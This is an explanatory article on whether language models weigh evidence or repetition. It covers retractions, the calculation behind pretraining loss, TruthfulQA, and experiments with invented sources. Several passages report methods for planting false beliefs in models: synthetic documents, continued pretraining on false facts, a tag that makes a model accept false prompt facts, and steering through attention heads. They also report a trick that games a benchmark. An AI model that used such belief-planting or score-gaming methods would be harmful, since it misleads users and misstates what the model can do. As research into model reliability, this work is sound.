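# Teaching language models to weigh the evidence for a claim over how often it is repeated

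## What is the difference between a well-supported claim and a frequently repeated one?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of web pages, books, news stories, scientific papers, forum posts and other writing. Most of what it can state about the world comes from that text. A popular claim may appear on thousands of pages, however weak the evidence for it, while its correction appears on one. If a model accepted claims in proportion to how often they occur, it would confidently repeat common errors. Researchers have begun to test whether models do this and to look for ways to train them to weigh the evidence instead.

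The *evidential standing* of a claim is how strong its support is now, given the quality and independence of the evidence and any later correction. *Claim frequency* is how many times a body of text asserts the claim, including copies but not pages that mention the claim only to refute it. When a large trial reports its results or a journal withdraws a paper, a claim's standing can change in a day, but its frequency hardly changes because the old pages remain.

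### Three ways the two come apart

A *retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, for reasons such as error or misconduct. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that purported to link the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010 because it contained false claims.

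Retracting a paper removes the support it lent to a claim but does not by itself show that the claim is false. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors on when to retract, and its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) list plagiarism, duplicate publication and unethical research as grounds alongside unreliable findings. A plagiarised result may still be true. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the 2025 revision adds papers whose authorship nobody can verify and papers from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. The evidence against a link between MMR and autism came from large studies that looked for one, rather than from a retraction. The 2026 review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* cites several of these studies, including a Danish study of 657,461 children that found no association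 even in children at high risk.

The retracted text also stays in circulation. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in its *Scientific Misconduct* guidance, asks that retracted articles remain public with a clear label. Such a label is *metadata*, information about a document rather than part of its content, and metadata is easily separated from the document. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) found that the medical database PubMed shows a banner on a retracted paper, but when a researcher downloads the record into reference software, only an inconspicuous field still carries the warning.

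Other claims become outdated without being withdrawn. A *superseded claim* is one that was once accepted or true, but that later evidence, guidance or events have replaced. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until work in the 1980s showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes a large share of them. The older papers were honest reports, and journals had no reason to retract them. They carry no notice that better evidence exists, so a reader has to know the newer work and compare.

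A claim can be well supported when it is made and later become out of date. For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011, and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. When they traced a sample of the disagreements between sites to their causes, out-of-date values explained 34% of those for stocks and 11% of those for flights. One site had stopped refreshing its stock data at the start of June, and by July only 6% of its values were correct. An old share price was correct at the time, and readers can tell when it applied if the page gives a date.

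### What training rewards

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

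Truth does not enter into the penalty. Suppose that a phrase about some food and some disease occurs 1,000 times in the text, and that the next word is "causes" 900 times and "prevents" 100 times. If the model gives "causes" the probability *p* and "prevents" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. The best forecast mirrors the proportions in the text. It makes no difference to the sum whether the 900 pages report 900 separate studies, or one press release and 899 copies of it.

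In real text, the phrase comes with context, such as the layout of a journal article, the slang of a forum or a date, and training rewards the model for using any of it that improves its predictions. The model may therefore learn who asserts what, and come to predict "causes" on a forum and "prevents" in a journal. Only experiments can show which of the two answers it gives when somebody asks a plain question without that context.

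*Finetuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as questions paired with good answers. In its basic form, it uses the same penalty and the same kind of adjustment as pretraining. Developers usually add a stage in which people or other models score the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This can make a model more accurate on the subjects the examples cover, and perhaps more cautious in general. But both stages train the model on answers without marking which pretraining documents deserved belief, and a scorer who shares a common misconception will reward answers that repeat it.

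### What ten copies are worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, shows how much it matters whether sources are independent. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. We start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A report that favours a claim 2 to 1 is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

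Suppose the claim that some supplement prevents migraine starts at even odds. Ten reports each favour it 2 to 1, and one strong trial counts 20 to 1 against it.

- If the ten reports are independent, meaning that each reached the claim separately, their ratios multiply: 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The trial divides this by 20. The final odds are 51.2 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 98%.
- If the ten are copies of a single report, they count once. The final odds are 2 ÷ 20, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

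The page count is ten to one whether the ten pages are independent reports or copies. Five independent reports would have been enough to outweigh the trial, but no number of copies would have been.

The second calculation rests on an assumption, that the copying does not depend on whether the claim is true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made it precise: Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a layperson should be swayed by the number of experts on one side. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for the events that a first and a second source assert it. The likelihood ratio of the two assertions together is

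[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)].

The first factor measures how strongly the first source alone supports the claim. If the second source is just as likely to repeat the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second factor equals 1 and the repetition adds no evidence. Goldman points out that this holds even if the second source doesn't always repeat the first. The chance of repetition could be 80% or 40%, as long as it is the same either way.

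In practice, the assumption that a reprint is equally likely whether the claim is true or false will often be slightly wrong, and small differences matter. Suppose that nine editors see the first migraine report and each decides separately whether to reprint it, with a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, because a few of them telephone a specialist first. Each reprint then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.2, and all nine together multiply them by about 5, which raises the claim's probability to 34% instead of leaving it at 9%. Goldman allows for the same effect among experts, since someone who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees has added some evidence, though less than a separate experiment would. But if false stories are more exciting and editors reprint them more readily, each copy is a small piece of evidence against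 the claim.

### Claims that go on being cited

Two statistics about irrigation show that a claim can be widely repeated with very few independent sources behind it. Thousands of papers and policy documents state that irrigated farming grows 40% of the world's crops or accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the citations through 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that make one of these claims or are cited for it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support give original data. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% of those for the water figure, end at a document that has no data or does not contain the number. For example, at least six works cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it.

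The earliest primary source Puy and colleagues could find for that figure was a projection for the year 2000 about grain, not all crops. Later authors also dropped the hedges. One paper gave the share as 40–45%, and a paper citing it gave 40%.

When Puy and colleagues recalculated the two numbers from the available models and datasets, irrigation's share ranged from 18% to 50% for wheat and maize, and from 45% to 90% for water withdrawals. Both familiar figures lie inside those ranges, so none of this refutes them. But the claims lack the precision and broad independent confirmation that a count of 3,693 documents would suggest.

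Wakefield's paper, by contrast, is cited mostly by its critics. Suelzer and colleagues read 1,153 works that cite it and classified each by its attitude to the paper. They judged 838 (72.7%) negative and only 94 (8.2%) affirmative, with 45 of the affirmative ones dating from 2004 or later. Even so, of the 502 citing works that appeared from 2011 to 2018, 142 mentioned neither the partial nor the full retraction. Because most of the citations are negative, anyone who counted every mention as an assertion would greatly overestimate how often the scholarly literature makes the paper's claim.

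Less notorious retracted papers attract less scrutiny. The 2025 study *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* counted 5,693 citations to retracted nursing papers, 47.2% of which came at least a year after the retraction. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024), 621 of 792 papers were cited at least once after retraction, and 238 were cited more often after retraction than before. These totals include both approving and critical citations, and papers retracted long ago have had more time to collect late citations, so the totals set only an upper limit on continued belief in the papers.

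Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, provide firmer evidence of harm. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) summarises the 2025 VITALITY study, which found 1,330 retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses. The retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled result in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and evidence from the distorted reviews reached 157 clinical guideline documents. A guideline can therefore make a claim that rests partly on a retracted trial without mentioning the trial.

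### Why frequency is still evidence

People also take repetition as a sign of truth. In a classic 1977 experiment, participants rated statements as more likely to be true if they had heard them in an earlier session. Psychologists have often treated this as a bias, but Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend it as a sensible habit. The Great Pyramid has only one present height, so people who get it right all give the same answer, while wrong answers vary. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. If true and false statements are equally likely to become familiar, a familiar statement is more likely true than false whenever more than half of the statements a person encounters are true.

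Reber and Unkelbach concede that nobody has directly measured that share. They also make an exception for cases where one specific falsehood has become established, and a discredited claim that is still widely copied is such a case.

In the stock and flight data, the most common value across websites was correct for 90.8% of the stock items that Li and colleagues could check and for 86.4% of the flight items. For stocks, the most common value was right 98% of the time when more than half of the sites gave it, but 43% of the time when only about a tenth did. A stock value counted as correct if it matched the majority view among five prominent finance sites, so the stock figures partly measure agreement with well-known sources. The flight figure is more reliable because it was checked against the airlines' own records.

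Copying did the most damage in the flight data, where one group of four linked sites was right only 53% of the time. When Li and colleagues kept only one site from each group that appeared to share data, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 86.4% to 92.7%. Even without the known copies, that answer was wrong for about one flight item in fourteen.

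## Do pretrained models follow how often a claim appears?

As the example of "causes" and "prevents" showed, a model gets the lowest average penalty in pretraining when its probabilities match the proportions in the text. If a share *f* of the documents that answer a question give answer A, the rest give answer B, and the model assigns A the probability *p*, the slope of the average penalty as *p* changes is −*f*/*p* + (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*). The slope is negative when *p* is below *f* and positive when *p* is above *f*, so the penalty is lowest at *p* = *f*.

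Training pulls a model strongly towards the majority claim. If A appears in 90% of the documents and B in 10%, a model that matches these proportions has an average penalty of 0.33 (in natural logarithms). Even if B is correct, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 2.08, more than six times as high, and further training will move it back towards the majority.

The same holds for any number of answers. The average penalty is the entropy of the answers in the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. No model can reduce the entropy. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the text, and it is zero only when they match.

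Software still has to turn these probabilities into an answer, and any method that favours likely answers exaggerates the majority. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the usual methods. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the model always answers A, and would do so even if A's majority in the text were 51% instead of 90%. Sampling draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, which gives A nine times in ten. Many systems sample at a reduced "temperature" τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5, A's share of the answers rises from 90% to almost 99%.

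### How context can separate the answers

A model predicts each token from the text before it, so the relevant proportions are those within a particular context. Suppose that 1,000 documents answer the question, 900 of them forum posts and 100 of them journal articles. A appears in 882 of the posts and 18 of the articles, so the total is again 900. A model that ignores the type of document has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that gives A a probability of 98% on forums and 18% in journals has an average penalty of 0.14. Training will favour the second model if the opening words reveal the type of document. Dates can help in the same way if A was the usual answer before some trial and B was after it.

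A plain question from a user has no such cue. If the question looks equally like either kind of document, the best prediction blends the two and gives A a probability of 0.9. If it looks like a forum post, the probability of A is even higher. A model can therefore store accurate information about who says what and still give the majority's answer.

Models also don't respond to every cue that a careful reader would. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The training instilled the claim equally well whether the documents cited real people and institutions, fictional ones or none. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly.

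### Frequent facts are easier to recall

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, compared how often facts appear in training text with how well a model recalls them. They used OLMo-7B, whose training text is searchable and mostly English, and asked it for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each of 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here "France" and "Paris". After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. Going from 100 documents to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

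Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall from frequency alone. For English, the best rule predicted a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents mentioned the pair, and it was right for 82% of the facts. Always predicting a correct answer would have done nearly as well, because the model answered about 80% of the English facts correctly. The model got only seven facts below the cut-off right, but it got about 200 above it wrong. Some exposure therefore seems close to necessary for recall, but a lot of exposure does not guarantee it.

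In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models, four designs in two sizes each, on the same copy of English Wikipedia to remove differences in training text. They counted how many sentences mention both halves of each fact. The models answered 79–89% of questions correctly for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26–33% for facts with fewer. Within each design, the larger model did better on the rarer facts but not consistently better on the common ones.

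Frequency also affects how a model answers when the prompt contradicts the training text, for instance by stating that Poland's capital is London. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) reports that, across 31 models, the memorised answer is more common from larger models and on questions about more frequent subjects, although the effect of frequency varies between model families.

### Frequent claims are usually true

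The facts in these tests are all true, so the results don't show that models follow frequency instead of evidence. A true fact that appears in many documents also tends to have more support in the text, and an ideal reader would know it better too. The studies establish that models need exposure to learn, but they don't show what a model does when the common answer is wrong.

A second weakness of the counts is that they measure how often two names appear together, not how often a text asserts the claim. A page stating that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism contains both "MMR" and "autism". Such a count would treat the many citations that criticize Wakefield's paper as repetitions of its claim.

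One way to hold truth constant is to state the same fact in two directions, such as "X is the parent of Y" and "Y is the child of X". Any evidence for one statement is also evidence for the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (2025) reports that models recognise a fact more readily when it is stated from an entity that is common in the training text to a rare one than in the reverse direction. When both entities are common, the difference is not significant. Frequency therefore affects how models judge equally true statements, though here it is the frequency of names rather than of claims.

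In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false statements about climate and kept those that each of three models correctly labelled false. They then reworded every statement in six ways that express uncertainty, such as a possibility, a question or a reported belief. After the rewording, the models stopped labelling about a quarter of the statements false. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to estimate, from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of that type.

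The more common a model estimated a statement to be, the less likely the model was to label it false. Each additional point in the estimate multiplied the odds of a verdict other than "false" by between 1.025 and 1.071, depending on the model. At the top of that range, ten points about double the odds. But for two of the three models, the estimates explained very little of the variation in verdicts. The statement's wording may also have influenced both the estimate and the verdict. Phrases like "it is believed that" changed the verdict about half the time. They may have raised the estimate because people often say such things, and made "false" a less likely verdict because a statement that some people believe a falsehood can itself be true. The estimates are also the models' own answers, and nobody compared them with the training text. Van de Sande and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

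### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of common false claims, has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In most model families the largest model was the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models learn more exactly how often claims appear in their training text.

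The result fits the calculation about training but is weak evidence for it. Lin and colleagues didn't count how often the misconceptions occur in any model's training text. They also arrived at 437 of the questions by discarding others that GPT-3 consistently got right, which deliberately lowered its score. Most of the models had no further training to make them helpful or accurate, so we can't infer much about current systems from the 58%.

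Scores on the test are also hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark team's response, introduced a version that offers one true and one false answer. It reports that models score about the same on both versions, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw much.

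The new version has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations, and not the question. It identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. Negation is the most useful clue, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. Current models come close to the human score on this version. Some of that may be real progress, but Namjoo and colleagues warn that training on a benchmark can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. They released a subset of 476 pairs with most of the surface clues removed. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date, so a model can lose marks for following newer evidence.

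Other evidence suggests that models do not just repeat popular belief. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people accepted myths, such as the claim that polygraphs accurately detect lies, more often than models did. The web contains both the myths and their refutations, in unknown proportions. Without counts of each, the comparison can't show whether the models learned to favour the better-supported side or whether the refutations are more common in their training text than the myths are in conversation.

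### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Researchers who write the training text themselves can control exactly how often each claim appears. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format, so neither kind was more frequent. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

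Researchers have usually tested such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this unfairly favours the correct one. Suppose a model only reproduces frequencies, and any of 12 slips could occur in a problem. The model can't predict which slip will appear, so it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each slip about 0.04. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, even though the model gives half its probability to errors.

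Krestnikov's remedy is to list every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many kinds of error there are. A score reliably above 50% shows a preference for the correct solution.

When the slips were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave correct solutions a share of 59.0%. The share rose to 77.6% when Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the slip that had occurred in the text. The usual test, which counts how often the correct solution has a higher average probability per token than that slip, gave 87.4%. These two older measures overstated the model's advantage over chance by three to four times. A second set of problems gave 59.4%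 at the same model size, and models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8% on new problems.

Smaller models in the main experiment scored below 50%, from 18.6% to 44.1%, because they spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in their text, and the measure counts all of it as error. They were not favouring the errors they had seen. Even a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen only correct solutions scored just 64.1% on a similar test. The measure could therefore miss a small model's slight preference for correct solutions.

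The advantage disappeared when the errors followed one consistent rule. Correct solutions then had a share of 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. The shortfall from 50% is mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters stayed within a percentage point of 50%.

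A further experiment shows that the usual test can be misleading. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million parameters on text in which half the solutions were wrong, and varied the number of false rules that produced the wrong solutions.

| False rules in the text | How often the correct solution beats one wrong solution | Correct solution's share against all wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
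| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's win rate from slightly under half of the comparisons to almost four in five, but its share of the probability stayed the same. Krestnikov first took the increase as a sign that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, since one correct rule takes less storage than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov withdrew that argument after measuring the shares.

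The better-supported explanation is that an error gets a smaller share of the probability when the model can't predict it. In another experiment, Krestnikov let one visible digit of the problem determine which error appeared. Models could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with about 55% when the errors were unpredictable. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the text, and some of the fall may reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic. One of the consistent rules was an exception, which Krestnikov can't explain. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication and the remaining steps were correct, the correct solution kept a share of 55.6% in the largest model of that experiment.

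### When the wrong answer is in the majority

Krestnikov also varied the share of solutions that followed a consistent false rule. When the share was 60%, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When it was 80%, the model did so in 90%. Each problem here has only one wrong solution, so the pairwise test is fair.

Random slips did much worse when they were in the majority. With four slips for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. The rest was divided among about eight possible slips, so the correct solution could easily be the most likely single answer. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of familiarity also relied on there being many ways to be wrong.

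This matters for discredited claims because copying makes errors consistent. When many people misremember a statistic independently, they produce different numbers, and the right one may still be the most common, whereas pages that copy a retracted finding all contain the same error.

The comparison with real text is limited because a model can work out the correct solution to a mathematics problem, but can't tell from a person's name which university they attended. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan". When half the text was altered, models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they didn't favour the true version there either. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

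Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repetition can displace facts that a model has already learned. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal. The text imitated news, forums, encyclopaedias and other kinds of writing, and a fixed proportion of it gave a false version of the fact, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

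- When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time.
- At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time.
- At 90% and 100%, they gave it more than 55% of the time.

Between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version, whatever the proportion of false text. Of the remaining answers, somewhere between a third and a half were false when the text was evenly split, so earlier training did little to preserve the true answers. When all the text was false, answers had visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens. Preferences tended to stay stable for long periods and then change quickly, and they shifted more for everyday facts than for specialised ones. But the extra training covered only these 52 facts. In an ordinary update, the same false sentences would be a tiny fraction of the text and might have less effect.

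A result from Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looks at first like a direct measure of belief against repetition. They wanted a model that would accept any false fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about 40 false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested it on 80 other false facts. The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the tagged fact without mentioning where it came from. It was 0.08 before training, 0.21 with either one or ten documents per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. (The paper's text gives 0.08 as the figure for one document, but its table shows that this is the untrained model.)

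The model had never trained on the facts in the test, so these numbers measure how quickly it learns a general habit of accepting what is in the tag, not how repeating a claim affects belief in that claim. Repetition soon stopped helping the model learn this habit, and training on more facts helped much more. With 100 documents per fact, the belief rate on a test of simple questions was 0.65 after training on 100 different facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

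### What happens inside a model that has learned both answers

A model trained on text with two contradictory answers to a question could in principle learn both, along with a way of judging between them. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for such a mechanism in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another on a set without the contradictions.

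A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens translates the state after each layer into a provisional prediction. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies' predictions became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the predictions of the copy without contradictions kept converging on a single answer, while the other copy's became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers. Churina and colleagues likewise found that the damage from false text was concentrated in late layers.

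Pham and colleagues then intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given and multiplied their output by five. This switched the model to that answer in 84–99% of cases, depending on the model. For conflicts about real people and events, the rate was 48–78%, perhaps because earlier pretraining had associated those names with many other things.

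Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism for settling conflicts by searching for heads that took part in many different ones. Replacing those heads' activity with their activity in the copy without contradictions changed the answer in only 5–52% of the fictional cases and 3–29% of the real ones. They tentatively conclude that separate pathways retrieve the two answers, and that the pathway the prompt activates more strongly determines the model's answer. A finer search might still find a shared mechanism.

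Their experiment could not have shown a model weighing evidence, though, because neither biography had more support than the other. Testing whether better evidence strengthens one of the pathways would require conflicting documents that differ in reliability but have the same number of copies.

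## Do models learn during training to trust some sources more than others?

Several groups have run experiments close to this question, using invented sources whose records they control. *Source reliability* is how often a source's claims turn out to be true. A model that learned which sources are more reliable could give more weight to a new claim from a source with a good record, even if few pages repeat it. "Trust" here means only that the model's later answers depend more on what that source claimed.

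### Random tags as sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) started with questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, or aliases. A training question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first string is a tag of six random characters that represents the source. The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so any difference in how it treated them had to come from the experiment.

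They finetuned a version of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

- In the first stage, 1,000 aliases had a definition with a reliable tag, and the answers in the training text fitted the named person. Another 1,000 had a definition with an unreliable tag, and the answers never fitted. A definition might link abc to Socrates, for instance, while the answers placed abc in the UK.
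- In the second stage, the model read only definitions. They linked new aliases to new people, 320 with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designed the training to produce it. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well during training, so it must have made more use of the definitions tagged reliable when answering, rather than memorising them better.

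Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant", and show them in graphs averaged over 20 runs rather than as single figures. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right. The model never learned to completely ignore definitions marked with the unreliable tag. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition.

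In a further experiment, they varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were right. The model treated the tags alike when each was right half the time, and differently as they became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with that tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one. The source's record then counted for more than the five training answers about that alias. However, the test required a name, which the definition states and the answers only hint at. Trusting sources by their record would help with most claims, but it would fail on Wakefield's paper, which appeared in one of the most respected medical journals.

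The tag also had to come early. When it was at the end of the definition, after the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions and weakened on the others. A tag at the end comes too late to influence how the model processes the name. A retraction notice at the end of a paper may also come too late. Developers who add source names to pretraining text therefore have a reason to put them first.

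The effect became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can only discover that a definition is false if it already knows relevant facts, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. They reproduced the effect in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger GPT-Neo models. They also found a weak effect, with high statistical confidence, in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers that needs no outside knowledge. Small models may therefore be limited by what they know rather than by size itself.

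The second stage also introduced a third tag, absent from the first. On the direct questions, the model did better on aliases defined with this unknown tag than on those defined with the reliable one. If it had only learned to trust the reliable tag and distrust the unreliable one, its performance with the unknown tag should have fallen between the two. Perhaps the first stage reduced the model's trust in both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they trained a model on the text of both stages at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

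### Other tests of learned reliability

The two tags never disagreed about the same alias. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tests direct contradictions. A reliable and an unreliable source describe the same invented chatbots but make conflicting claims about which task each one does. For some chatbots, the training text also includes demonstrations, which match the reliable source's claims. The test is whether the model follows that source on chatbots without demonstrations, where both claims have equal support. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites this work and that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as showing that models absorb more from reliable sources. It interprets the results as a kind of inference, in which the source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its claims fit the rest of the training text.

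*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) found a similar effect in the newer Qwen3 model. An annotation marked one option in each multiple-choice question, and the researchers varied how often it marked the right one. The more reliable the annotation had been in training, the more often the model followed it afterwards. But the annotation appeared beside the question, so the result concerns how a model uses a cue it can see, which is easier than remembering who made a claim in a document it read long before.

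### What might produce the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms. One concerns the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters, known as its gradient. If a definition and the questions about the same person push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. They measured this after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The directions were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, as the explanation requires. (A second measure, based on distance, showed no difference or the opposite one, probably because the pushes from reliable definitions were also larger.)

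Earlier theory suggests that training in small batches, where each adjustment averages over only a few examples, encourages this kind of alignment. The effect did weaken as the batches grew, and nearly vanished when each adjustment used the whole training set. But overall accuracy also fell, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The other possible mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learn to draw on only one of them when it answers. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify from a question about an alias which tag its definition had carried. With the usual word order, the probe failed. The model therefore probably doesn't recall where a claim came from and use that to judge the claim. It could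 still retrieve information only from the place where reliable definitions are stored, without recalling the tag.

Models keep some information about how they learned a fact. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was finetuned in six stages, its average activity for the facts from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order the stages were trained. At least in these two set-ups, then, it is easier to find a trace of when the model learned something than of who asserted it.

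Another interpretation is that the model learned to read the tags as "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation helpful but don't think it would have predicted the result. They also tried using those words as the tags, without a first stage of training. Definitions with "is" had a stronger effect than those with "is not" when the question asked for the name, but not when it asked about attributes such as the person's country. So even an explicit denial did not reliably stop the model from connecting the alias with the person.

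### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Random tags show what a model can learn about sources. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead tested for preferences that models had already learned in pretraining. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and used GPT-4 to help write biographies in different styles. For each comparison, a person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets disagreed on every detail. They finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these biographies, then checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability. Because both versions appeared equally often, a model that followed only frequency would choose each style about half the time.

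| Comparison | Model prefers the first version, all details | Birth dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
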